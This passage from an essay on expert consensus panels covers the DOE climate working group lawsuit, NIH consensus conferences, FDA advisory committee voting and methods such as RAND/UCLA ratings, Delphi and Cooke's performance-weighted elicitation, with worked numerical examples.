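The government wanted this panel's work for a decision it was already planning. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its Endangerment Finding, which concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding underpins US rules on emissions, and by 2025 the EPA was planning to rescind it. On 19 April a political appointee at the Energy Department told the group that its task was to update the science relevant to the finding. Five days later an official wrote that the EPA would wait for the group's work and include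 it in its rulemaking. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes both emails. The fund, an environmental charity, was suing the department and chose which emails to quote, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for these two.

The department published the group's report, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, in July 2025. The five wrote that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive policies to limit emissions could do more harm than good. The EPA cited the report 22 times in its proposal to rescind the finding.

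More than 85 scientists and other experts replied with a 459-page document in which they called the report biased, full of errors and unfit for guiding policy. One of them, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, summarises the complaints in *The Fix is Still In*, a post he reissued in November 2026. He says the group quoted studies selectively, left out contrary results and made simple mistakes because it misunderstood the science (Dessler, 2026). The critics were also self-selected, so their number proves little by itself. Their specific complaints carry more weight because anyone with the training can look up a study and check whether the five quoted it fairly.

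McKitrick defends the process in *How A Highly Politicized “Follow The Science” Crowd Is Using Litigation*, writing that the group demanded and received complete editorial independence, never met the EPA's team and gave no policy advice. He also argues that it was more open than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, because the public could comment on the group's draft, whereas IPCC reviewers have to keep drafts confidential. He has a point about confidentiality, and NIH's panels drafted in private too. But editorial independence is little protection when an official has chosen only people who already doubt the prevailing view, because he has no need to edit what they write.

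The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. In early September, the day before the government's reply was due, Wright disbanded the group, and the government then argued that the case was moot. The only other argument it made for the department was that the act exempts groups that merely exchange facts or information with officials. On 17 September Judge William Young rejected that argument, finding that the report contained advice and recommendations. But he declined to order the immediate release of the group's records, because he did not think the plaintiffs would suffer irreparable harm without them.

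In December the government stopped contesting the claims against the department, and Young ordered it to hand over the records. The records indicated that the group had met in secret at least 18 times. They also included an email of 4 August in which Koonin warned that messages to department addresses were subject to open-records law and urged the authors to write only to one another, except on department business. RealClimate, a blog critical of the group, reproduces the email in *A peek behind the curtain…* (2026). According to the post, the department's own reviewers sent mostly hostile comments, which led only to trivial edits.

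On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the group had been a federal advisory committee. In a judgment quoted in Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*, he wrote that the department had broken the rules on open meetings, public records and fair balance. He treated these violations as established because the department had not denied them. The court therefore did not have to decide what a fair balance of climate scientists would be, and it did not rule on whether the report was correct.

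The plaintiffs had also wanted Young to void the group's creation and order the report taken off the department's website. He instead declared that releasing the records had remedied the harm of withholding them, and he dismissed the EPA from the case. The report was still on government websites that day, according to the president of the Union of Concerned Scientists. In November, Dessler wrote that one of the report's authors had told him about a revised version.

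### Checking a panel's membership

A reader can answer most of these questions from a panel's website and an hour of searching. The first two matter most, because a sponsor who controls everything can get the verdict it wants even when the panelists are honest.

1. Who chose the members, and could outsiders nominate anyone?
2. Did the same people write the questions and pick the speakers?
3. What has each member already published or said on the topic? On a balanced panel, would each side accept its advocates as able ones?
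4. Who pays the members, and would any of them earn less if the verdict went the other way? Include practitioners as well as people with company money.
5. Can at least two members check the most technical part of the evidence?
6. Which group would be most likely to object to the verdict, and did anyone from it sit on the panel or speak to it?
7. Can the sponsor remove members whose advice it dislikes? The US health secretary dismissed the government's vaccine advisers in 2025, so the risk is a real one for standing committees.

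## Gathering the evidence and hearing it in public

A neutral panel starts out knowing little about its topic, so it depends heavily on what the organisers give it to read. In the 1980s NIH panellists relied on a bibliography with abstracts, some overview articles and the speakers' talks. According to Baratz, the sponsoring institute's coordinator decided how far back to search and which keywords to use, and librarians at the National Library of Medicine ran the search. The same coordinator supplied the overview articles. NIH told speakers to present all the relevant data. A panellist who doubted that a speaker had done so could check the abstracts, but an abstract rarely mentions how many patients dropped out of a trial or which analyses the investigators tried first.

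### Complaints about the data

Perry, the coordinating office's former director, wrote in 1987 that critics had accused NIH of giving some panels incomplete data. They also complained that people had overinterpreted or misrepresented the data, and that panels had made recommendations without evidence.

In 1985 a panel favoured treating breast cancer with adjuvant chemotherapy, which doctors give after surgery to kill any remaining cancer cells. Levitt and colleagues re-examined five of the papers the panellists had used and found problems in how the investigators had run the trials or analysed the results, which made them doubt the favourable findings. They didn't examine everything the panel had read, and a flawed trial can still reach the right answer, so they didn't show that the panel was wrong about chemotherapy. But a reader has less reason to rely on a panel that takes such papers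 at face value.

Levitt's group also wanted the search to go beyond the usual literature, because investigators may never publish a trial that finds nothing. Suppose twenty teams test a useless drug and one gets a favourable result by chance. If only that team and three others publish, the panel reads four trials, one of them favourable, and the drug looks promising.

The panel at the 1984 cholesterol conference recommended that all Americans from the age of two eat less fat, saturated fat and cholesterol. It relied on a trial in which men at high risk of heart disease took either cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, or a placebo. Men on the drug had 19% fewer heart attacks and deaths from heart disease, but their risk of dying from any cause was only slightly lower, and that difference could easily have been due to chance. The panel also used comparisons between countries and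 studies of migrants. Ahrens and Kolata, writing separately, objected that results from high-risk men could not support advice to everyone else.

Suppose 10 in every 100 high-risk men would have a heart attack over some period. A 19% reduction would prevent about two attacks per 100 men. If only 1 in 1,000 people in the general population would have one, the same reduction would prevent about two per 10,000. The benefit per person is a hundred times smaller, so a side effect too rare to matter for the high-risk men could easily outweigh it in the general population.

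### The systematic review

By the late 1990s, Fins writes, NIH staff had begun preparing systematic reports on the literature so that panellists would all have the same evidence. Later, NIH obtained a full systematic review for each conference under a contract with the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

Reviewers who fix their rules in advance have to decide where they will search and which studies they will accept before they know what they'll find. This matters because the choice of studies can determine the answer. In an invented case, three trials find that a drug reduces deaths by 30%, 26% and 0%, and the trial that found no effect is twice as large as each of the others. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, would normally give the large trial more weight. If it counts double, the pooled reduction is

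(30 + 26 + 2 × 0) / 4 = 14%.

If the reviewers leave out the large trial because its researchers lost track of too many patients, the answer is 28%. Either choice might be defensible, but reviewers who choose after seeing the results can pick the answer they want.

The review addressed much of what Perry's critics had complained about. The coordinator no longer controlled the search, and panellists could check the speakers' claims against the review. The review alone could not stop a panel from overinterpreting what it read, as critics thought the cholesterol panel had done.

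The audience gained less from the review because NIH published it on the third and last day of the conference, together with the panel's statement. Until then, people in the hall had only the speakers' account of the findings and could not look up which trials the reviewers had excluded. Anyone who noticed an omitted trial that afternoon was too late to raise it in public. NIH could easily have avoided this by publishing the review when it sent it to the panel.

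### What is left to judge

Fins asks what was left for the panellists to decide once they had the facts. Miriam Solomon had raised a similar question in 2007, wondering whether a formal meta-analysis might be quicker than a conference and at least as good.

Reviewers also have to judge how much it matters that trials differ in their design, patients and funding, and that some are never published. Fins reports that Solomon herself thinks evidence-based medicine, the movement that made systematic reviews standard, is more fallible than its supporters admit.

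Even a perfect review can't settle the question the cholesterol panel faced. Reviewers can report exactly what happened to high-risk men who took a drug, but whether a healthy six-year-old should eat differently depends on how similar the two cases are and how much trouble a small benefit is worth.

Doctors may also need answers to questions the trials didn't cover. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel (2014), in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, distinguish an answer's accuracy from its adequacy, or how well it meets the needs of the person asking. Their example is a map of the Paris Metro, which distorts distances and directions but shows passengers where to change trains. A map showing every detail of the city would be more accurate but useless to them.

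One example is a 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach. Trials had shown that antibiotics helped infected patients with ulcers, and the panel recommended treating all of them. But many infected people have no ulcer, and a pooled estimate from the ulcer trials would not have helped their doctors decide what to do. The panel advised against routinely testing for or treating the infection in these people, because there was no convincing evidence that treatment would help. It also called for trials in patients with indigestion but no ulcer.

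A review can settle less when the evidence is thin. If it finds only three poor trials, the panel has to decide whether they justify doing anything, whereas it may have little to add to twenty good ones.

### What the public session is for

A panel could read a review at home and discuss it by telephone, so flying in sixteen panellists and twenty-one speakers is worth the money only if meeting in public achieves something that reading and a phone call wouldn't.

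The main purpose of a public hearing is to expose the evidence to challenge. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel call this contestability, and they think it gives conferences an advantage over simply adding up experts' opinions. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alison Wylie, in which professors judged an imaginary job candidate from a CV. Two thirds would have hired Mark Miller, but fewer than half would have hired Karen Miller, whose CV was identical. A vote would have preserved the professors' bias, whereas in a discussion somebody might have asked what was wrong with Karen's publications.

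NIH tried to invite speakers from every side of a dispute, and the panel could question all of them. But Solomon points out that NIH designed the process to remove only three sources of bias: government pressure, commercial pressure and the panellists' own earlier research. It did not address the order of the speakers, the chair's style or the advantage of speaking well. A persuasive surgeon with a weak trial might therefore sway the panel more than a less articulate statistician who can see the trial's flaws.

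The session should also let the people affected speak, because they may know things that the investigators never measured, such as which side effects make patients stop taking a drug. In *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* (2022), the philosopher Stéphanie Debray examines the recording of a 2002 conference on hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. On the third morning, when the audience commented on the draft, ordinary citizens hardly spoke. One patients' representative asked the panel to advise against any alcohol until researchers knew how much was safe. Many of the other speakers were academics, some of whom had apparently given talks to the panel already. People queued to speak, and not all of them got a turn. Debray could not identify everyone, but the arrangement clearly favoured people used to speaking at conferences, and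 reserving the first half-hour for patients would have helped.

A public session also shows outsiders some of the panel's reasoning. Anyone watching can note what worried the panellists and later check whether their statement addresses it. NIH broadcast its later conferences live on the internet and kept the recordings, so people could do this without travelling to Bethesda, though the panels still drafted their statements in private.

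Finally, reading the draft in public lets the audience catch errors. The hepatitis panel finished writing at about half past three in the morning, when tired members could easily make mistakes. When the chair read the draft a few hours later, the audience of about 300 offered more than 50 comments. Some people said the panel's prevalence figures were too low or out of date. Others asked about doses for particular groups of patients or pointed out studies it had left out. One explained that age at infection, rather than a patient's current age, affects how likely the disease is to progress. Another concern was that insurers might use the panel's wording to decide what to pay for. According to Debray, the panel adopted some of the suggestions in its final statement.

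The reading also gives angry opponents a public platform, as the breast screening panel found in 1997. Still, surprisingly few programmes copied it. Debray cites a comparison of ten national programmes by McGlynn, Kosecoff and Brook in which only NIH held a public forum on the finished draft. The official French method holds the public session before the drafting, so the audience never hears the text it might have corrected.

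### How an audience changes a committee

People may speak differently when they know that outsiders will learn what they said. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the Federal Reserve body that sets US interest rates. Staff recorded its meetings, but most members believed that no full record survived. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Fed agreed to publish them after a delay of several years. Economists could then compare what members said before and after they knew their words would be published.

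Alan Greenspan, the committee's chairman, warned the Senate Banking Committee in 1993 that his colleagues would stop trying out half-formed ideas if these might soon become public, and that the record would become bland.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, modelled how publishing a committee's debates can discourage dissent. The members in their model have "career concerns", meaning they want outsiders to think them competent. A member may keep quiet about a doubt if a better-known colleague disagrees, because readers will probably assume that the colleague is right. She has less to lose when the debate is private. Meade and Stasavage tested the model on a dataset they had built from the deliberations of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee. They found that members dissented less from the chairman after 1993, when the committee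 agreed to publish its transcripts.

Publishing transcripts can make members conform, but it also gives a member who wants to look competent a reason to prepare. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for both effects. They used software to sort the words in the transcripts into topics, and found large changes in how members spoke after 1993. The economy and the issues also changed, so comparing before and after could mislead. They therefore compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to make, with long-serving ones. They measured the effect of publication as the change among newer members minus the change among long-serving ones.

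Here is an invented example of the calculation. Before 1993, both groups challenge the chairman in 30% of meetings. Afterwards newer members do so in 15% and long-serving members in 25%. The effect is

(15 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −10 percentage points.

The five-point fall among long-serving members might only reflect a calmer economy, so the calculation subtracts it. If publication also made those members more cautious, the calculation understates publication's effect.

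Hansen and colleagues found evidence that publication made members both better prepared and more conformist. They then measured members' influence on the discussion and concluded that the gain from preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. So Greenspan was partly right about what members would do, but his overall forecast looks too pessimistic.

These results carry over to consensus panels only loosely. Fed officials meet regularly for years and are judged on their past speeches and votes. NIH's panellists met for three days on a topic outside their own research, so they had less reputation at stake, and both effects would probably be weaker. The chair's role also differs. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change in interest rates passes almost one-for-one into the final decision, while other members'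 preferences have little effect. A doubter's silence may therefore make no difference at the Fed, but it could matter more on a panel that has to agree on every sentence, because one doubter there can change the text.

Members who know that every word will become public may also settle their differences privately, over dinner for instance, and read out prepared positions the next day. The transcript would then show a harmonious committee, and readers could not tell that members had disagreed, or why.

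NIH's arrangement looks like a sensible compromise. Panellists who had to question experts in front of hundreds of people had a reason to do their reading, and they could still change their minds in private. But closed meetings have group pressures too, and the Fed results are some reason for a panel to record its executive session and publish the transcript a few years later.

### Did the conferences come too late?

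Solomon doubts that NIH's conferences settled medical disputes at all. She argues that they usually met after the researchers had reached agreement, and so "miss the intended window of epistemic opportunity". During the long planning period, new trials could appear and specialists could make up their minds. She calls the conferences rituals because, in her view, they mainly spread an existing result to doctors, insurers and the public.

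She relies mainly on two cases. The 1994 conference on *Helicobacter pylori* took place after the important trials, when researchers and many leading clinicians already agreed on antibiotics for ulcers. The 2002 hepatitis panel, she says, repeated what the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had stated the year before. She also cites John Ferguson, who directed the programme for many years and wrote in 1993 that organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform doctors. Kosolosky dismisses this as an appeal to authority, which seems too quick because Ferguson was in a position to know and had little reason to make his own programme look unnecessary.

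Solomon adds that the conferences did not resolve existing disagreements among researchers. She observes that physicists and geologists who disagree look for more evidence, and she asks why eminent doctors in a hotel conference room should be able to resolve a controversy among medical researchers. She thinks only evidence should settle a question.

This is a good argument against treating a panel's statement as a scientific discovery, but a less convincing one against panels themselves. The woman deciding about a mammogram in 1977 could not leave the question open for ten years, as physicists usually can. Solomon accepts that people who must act together on a policy may need a negotiated consensus, and she thinks European conferences that openly considered policy suited their purpose better than NIH's did.

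Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply first that two cases are too few. NIH had held more than 157 conferences, and Solomon doesn't explain why these two are typical. Debray defends her by saying that all the conferences followed much the same procedure and criteria. But that can't show when the researchers in each field reached agreement, which Solomon's claim depends on. The conferences on Reye's syndrome and liver transplantation fit poorly with her claim about timing, because both were held while the central question was still open. They fit her other claim rather well, since neither conference settled the question.

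Their second reply is that there are two kinds of agreement. They call agreement among specialists an academic consensus. An interface consensus forms where science meets society, among a wider group that may include other professionals, officials and laypeople. It needs some agreement among specialists to start from, so a conference held after the specialists have agreed isn't necessarily late. Its job is to work out what their agreement means for everyone else and to send them the questions they have overlooked.

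A disagreement over breast cancer screening has been cited as evidence that panels do more than repeat what researchers already think. NIH's 1977 panel supported mammography for women over 50, but a Danish panel in 1983 did not recommend general screening even for that group. Solomon attributes the disagreement to differences in the countries' resources and values. The comparison would be stronger if the panels had met in the same year, because the evidence could have changed in six years.

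The hepatitis case partly supports both sides. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel say that the FDA had found only that the antiviral drug ribavirin was an appropriate treatment, whereas the panel asked which treatment was best. Debray checked a summary of the FDA's decision and found that it did not recommend ribavirin by itself. The FDA had allowed the company to sell it separately so that doctors could choose which form of interferon, another antiviral drug, to combine it with. The summary did not state which combination worked best, but the panel concluded that ribavirin worked better with pegylated interferon, a modified form, than with standard interferon.

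Solomon was therefore wrong that the panel only repeated the FDA. She seems right that it added nothing new to science, because it drew its conclusion from existing studies, including one that was not yet in print. The *Helicobacter* panel also discovered nothing, but it told doctors which infected patients not to treat and warned that widespread use of antibiotics could worsen resistance. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel show that this work is useful, but not that it takes a three-day conference. A few good clinicians with a systematic review might have done it just as well. Solomon noted in 2007 that nobody had checked whether NIH's conclusions were more accurate than those other methods would have produced.

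### Comparing the drafts

Debray proposes a way to find out at least what the public forum contributed. Recordings from 2000 onwards include the chair's reading of the whole draft. A researcher could transcribe the reading, list every comment and who made it, and then check the final statement for corresponding changes. Debray has made only a rough start, with the hepatitis conference.

A full study would have to separate substantive changes from stylistic ones. If nearly all the changes were stylistic, the forum would look more like the ritual that Solomon describes. If the panels often corrected facts or altered recommendations after a comment, Kosolosky and Van Bouwel would have better evidence than their two cases provide. The study could also show whether comments from patients ever led to changes, or only comments from other researchers.

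Specialists could compare the two versions of each passage without knowing which came first, and judge which better fitted the evidence available at the time. Counting changes would not be enough, because a panel can give in to a loud complaint and make its statement worse. The researcher would also need to look at passages that nobody had commented on, because panellists who reread their work will fix some mistakes without the audience's help.

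## Reaching a judgement behind closed doors

After the last talk on the second day, an NIH panel met in executive session until it had drafted its statement. The members who had outlined an answer to a question wrote that part of the statement, though Baratz notes that they all remained responsible for the whole. Someone from the FDA was usually available to explain a treatment's regulatory status.

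Dividing up the writing saved time, but it also encouraged deference. If three members have spent months on a drug's side effects, the others will hesitate to challenge their paragraph late at night. Sixteen people may then sign a statement that gives only those three members' view of the side effects.

Fatigue makes this worse. A panellist who objects at three in the morning is keeping fifteen colleagues from their beds, even though objecting is part of her job. Some participants, including chairs, found the shortage of time frustrating. Oliver, the critic of the cholesterol conference, thought NIH had forced a consensus on a highly controversial subject. He suggested letting experts meet for a full week, or giving a small group two years to review the literature and draft a report. Jacoby, the former NIH officer, saw a dilemma, because a panel also has to finish with something useful.

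More time would not remove the pressure to agree. *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health* reports interviews with members of three groups that wrote guidance for NICE, the body that advises the health service in England. Professional status influenced their discussions, and reaching agreement was sometimes painful. Yet no member wanted to dissociate themselves from the guidance when it came out. They may have persuaded one another, or come to feel they belonged to the group and should stand by it.

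Experts can also agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Scientific Consensus and Expert Testimony in Courts*, Miller mentions experts who hide their disagreements because they fear losing status, want material support or think a united front is better for the public. He calls the resulting agreement a non-cognitive consensus. Experts would probably reach it whether or not the claim was true, so it is not evidence for the claim.

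### What an agreed figure can hide

Suppose twelve panellists privately estimate the probability that a treatment works. Six say 90% and six say 30%. The average is

(6 × 90 + 6 × 30) / 12 = 60%,

so the panel writes that the treatment is "likely" to work. That describes nobody's view. Half the panel is nearly sure that it works and the other half thinks it probably doesn't. The median is no help, because it is 60% too. The panel could instead publish the two figures and the reason for the split, which might be a single trial that six members trust and six don't.

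Even when the estimates are close together, twelve of them may contain much less information than they seem to. Suppose each panellist's estimate differs from the truth by a random error with variance *s*², and any two panellists' errors have a correlation of *r*. The sum of *n* errors has variance *ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

(*s*²/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

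If the judges' errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance of the panel's average is *s*²/*n*. If *r* is 0.5, the variance for a panel of twelve is 6.5*s*²/12, so the panel is only as precise as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. Doubling its size to 24 raises that to 1.9, and no panel of any size can reach 2 with this correlation. Reducing *r* to 0.2 makes the original twelve as precise as 3.75 independent judges.

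Nobody can measure *r* for a panel that meets once, but it is unlikely to be small when the members share sources and, often, medical training. A sponsor with money for twelve more members would do better to replace a few of the existing ones with people trained differently. Even then, averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, such as trust in a faked trial.

### Votes that follow other votes

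The FDA's advisory committees provide some of the best evidence on how members influence one another, because they discuss and vote on new drugs and devices in public. Until 2007, members voted in turn, giving their reasons as they voted. The FDA then told them to vote simultaneously and explain afterwards, because it worried that later voters were copying earlier ones.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the change to estimate how often panellists had copied earlier votes. In their model, about half the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way. That situation did not arise often, so only about 9% of sequential votes were herding. Temporary members were more prone to it than standing members, which is a bad sign for consensus panels, where everyone is temporary.

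*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares transcripts and votes from 563 of these meetings, held between 1999 and 2016. The share of votes that were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26% after the change, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committee members. The paper also uses software to measure how varied each discussion was. After 2007, members covered a wider range of topics, shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. Slightly more than half the fall in unanimity seems to have come from these richer discussions.

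The paper's explanation is that a member who votes late can wait to hear what her colleagues think. If everyone votes at once, each member has to find out beforehand what the others know.

The recommendations may also have improved. Under the old rule, 6 of the 70 drugs (8.6%) that committees recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under the new rule. Among drugs that started without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. The committees recommended 72% of drugs after the change, up from 67% before it, so they had not simply become stricter.

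All the committees switched at once, so there was no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. There had also been less time for problems with the newer drugs to emerge. The fall in boxed warnings remained after adjustment for this, but withdrawals were too rare for a firm conclusion.

Speaking order can still affect votes when panel members vote simultaneously. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examines split votes on the FDA's panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members seated so that they spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If they were simply copying earlier speakers, they would have been more likely to join the majority. Whatever the cause, a chair can easily draw lots for the speaking order on each question.

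### Unanimity or a preset majority

NIH panels reached unanimity by redrafting the statement until no member would refuse to sign it. This prevents the majority from ignoring a lone member who has spotted an error, but it gives the same power to one who is merely stubborn. If each of twelve panellists would independently accept a draft with probability 0.9, all twelve would accept it only 28% of the time. Otherwise, someone has to give way or the panel has to find weaker wording.

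Fink and colleagues, whom Baratz cites, recommended that a group define consensus before it starts. They gave three examples of rules:

- Adopt any statement that at least a set percentage of members support.
- Have members rate each statement from 1 to 5, and accept those with a mean of 3 or more.
- Drop any statement that at least a set percentage vigorously oppose.

The rule a panel uses to define consensus can decide the outcome. Suppose eight of twelve members rate a statement 4 and the other four rate it 1. The statement passes if the rule requires a mean rating of at least 3, because its mean is exactly 3. It fails if the rule requires 80% support, because only 67% are in favour, or if a quarter of the members can block it. A chair who chooses the rule after seeing the ratings can therefore choose the verdict. Fixing the rule in advance prevents this, and publishing the count lets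 readers apply a stricter rule.

### Rating scales

Murphy, Sanderson and colleagues (1998), in *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development*, count a consensus method as formal only if its structure, process and output are explicit from the outset. Many formal methods use ratings. RAND, an American research organisation, publishes a manual for one of them, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which usually works as follows:

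1. Researchers review the literature and write a long list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient who might have the procedure.
2. Nine panellists privately rate the procedure for each scenario from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the reverse).
3. The panellists meet. Each sees the spread of ratings and their own position in it, but not who gave the others. They discuss the scenarios on which they differ.
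4. They rate every scenario again in private. Nobody has to agree with anyone.
5. Researchers take the median. A median of 7 to 9 means appropriate, 1 to 3 inappropriate, and 4 to 6 uncertain. If at least three members are in the top band and at least three in the bottom one, the result is uncertain whatever the median is.

The last rule catches the kind of split that an average hides.

In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested whether a different panel of nine people would reach the same verdict on hysterectomy and on coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. Specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew three panels for each procedure by stratified random sampling. Each procedure's three panels rated the same scenarios.

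On which heart scenarios were inappropriate, the panels agreed with one another 94 to 96% of the time. For hysterectomy the figures were 88, 70 and 74%. These rates flatter the panels, because two panels that call most scenarios acceptable will often agree by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. If two panels each call 5.5% of scenarios inappropriate, chance alone would make them agree on 0.055² + 0.945², or 89.6%, of all scenarios. If they actually agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.52. Shekelle and colleagues found the same kappa for inappropriate heart procedures across their three panels, and 0.51 for hysterectomy. The panels agreed much more closely on which patients needed the heart procedure, with a kappa of 0.83.

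The researchers then applied each panel's criteria to real patients. The proportion of operations classed as inappropriate was twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. No one had chosen the panellists to favour a particular result, so the differences came from who happened to be selected and what happened in each meeting. When a single panel meets once, there is no way to tell how much of its verdict is due to chance. Shekelle and colleagues concluded that the ratings might help to compare groups of patients but should not by themselves decide anyone's care.

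Guideline groups that don't share a rating procedure also reach different conclusions. *Reaching beyond the review of research evidence* mentions a comparison of 15 diabetes guidelines whose recommendations differed significantly even though they drew on similar evidence.

### What moves a group's ratings

In *An experimental study of determinants of the extent of disagreement*, Hutchings, Raine and colleagues (2005) report an English experiment on what drives such judgements. In 16 groups, 135 general practitioners (GPs) and 42 mental health professionals rated four treatments (three talking or behavioural therapies and antidepressants) for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. The researchers varied whether a group received a systematic review, whether it contained only GPs or a mixture, and whether members were to assume realistic or ideal resources.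 Members rated each scenario alone, met as a group with a facilitator, and rated it again.

The groups' ratings matched the research evidence in only 51% of 192 scenarios. A match was more likely if the group had received the review, if it contained only GPs, or if the evidence agreed with what clinicians already believed. The assumption about resources made no difference. In recordings of four of the discussions, members weighed the research against their clinical experience and their opinions of research evidence.

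It is hard to say how many of the mismatches were mistakes. A GP who has seen many patients with chronic fatigue may have good reason to doubt that a small trial applies to them. But the influence of prior belief is worrying, because it can affect judgements most when the evidence is thin.

None of the three design features had a significant effect on disagreement within groups. The review seems to have moved groups' judgements closer to the evidence without reducing disagreement among their members. Agreement within a group is therefore a poor guide to how closely it has followed the research.

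The advantage of GP-only groups counts against mixed panels, but it comes from one set of treatments. In *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, Hutchings and Raine (2006) still preferred mixed groups because they can take account of more opinions. Across 52 studies, they found that a participant's specialty affected judgements, but they found little general evidence about other factors. Organisers therefore have little evidence to show which way of running an executive session is best.

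### The Delphi method

A Delphi panel never meets. According to *Methodology matters VIII* (1998), RAND pioneered the method in the 1950s and 1960s to forecast technological events. Organisations have since used it for everything from measuring the quality of care to judging the risks of AI. In outline:

1. The organisers send each expert the same questions.
2. The experts answer separately, with reasons.
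3. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers or explain why they won't.
5. The organisers repeat the last two steps until they reach a stopping point, ideally one they fixed beforehand.

Anonymity helps because a junior statistician can contradict a famous surgeon without either of them losing face. But experts may still move towards the median simply because they can see it. Suppose three of them estimate a probability at 20%, 40% and 90%, and each then moves halfway to the median. The new estimates are 30%, 40% and 65%. The range has halved from 70 points to 35, although nobody has learned anything about the subject. If the expert at 90% was the only one who had read the crucial study, the panel has also lost its best-informed estimate. Organisers should therefore ask for a reason with every change and publish the first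 round of estimates beside the last.

An experiment with 213 English GPs and mental health professionals compared four Delphi groups with four groups that met between two rounds of private rating, a format called the nominal group technique. Members of the groups that met ended in closer agreement, but their judgements matched the research evidence no better. Results were also less consistent across these groups (kappas of 0.41 and 0.65) than across the Delphi groups (0.88 and 0.89). Discussion seems to have led each group to a slightly different answer, although four groups of each kind is a small number.

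### Weighting experts by their record

All the methods so far count members equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a form of structured elicitation that gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how much they know. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe it as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis to test. The steps are:

1. The organisers write the questions they want answered, along with some seed questions from the same field. They know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, suggest about ten.
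2. Each expert separately gives three figures for every question: a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The true value should fall between the outer two 90% of the time.
3. The organisers score each expert's calibration on the seed questions, meaning how well the stated probabilities match what happened.
4. They also score information, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.
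5. They multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off gets zero.
6. They use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the questions that matter.

To score calibration, let *p* be the shares of true values that should fall in the four intervals between an expert's figures: 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Let *s* be the shares that did. With *N* seed questions, the organisers calculate

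2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

and find the probability of a value at least this large if the expert's stated probabilities are right, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

In an invented example with ten seed questions, one true value falls below Anna's range, four fall in the lower half, five in the upper half and none above. The formula gives 1.5, and her calibration score is 0.68. Three true values fall below Ben's range, two in the lower half, two in the upper half and three above, so six fall outside when only one should have. The formula gives 15.0, and his score is 0.0018. Even if Ben's narrow ranges make his answers twice as informative as Anna's, his combined score is less than 1% of hers, although he would probably have sounded like the better expert in a meeting.

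People like Ben are common. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the method's 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015.

It is harder to establish whether the weights improve on a simple average. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that they did in 32 of the 33 applications. However, this test used the same seed questions that had determined the weights, which gave the weights an unfair advantage. A proper test would use the questions of interest, but the answers to those rarely become known.

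Researchers have therefore split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several such attempts. The decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found no clear advantage for the weights. But this test is biased against them. If Ben misses a question badly, leaving it out improves his record, so he gets extra weight on the question he got wrong.

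The paper on the 33 applications set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, averaging the results over every such split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 applications. If there were no difference between the methods, a result that good would occur about once in a thousand tries. Performance weights won because they were more informative, but equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions. Someone deciding how high to build a flood wall might prefer the wider, safer range that equal weights give.

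A harder problem is that the seed questions may not test the right skill. For the Reye's syndrome panel, organisers could have asked how many cases the surveillance system would record the following winter. An expert might forecast that well and still be poor at judging whether aspirin caused the disease. The thinner the evidence on a question, the harder it is to find similar questions with known answers. Hanea and Nane also call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. It makes most sense for quantities, such as a rate or a cost, that a panel can expect to misjudge by a large factor.

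### When to talk and when to estimate alone

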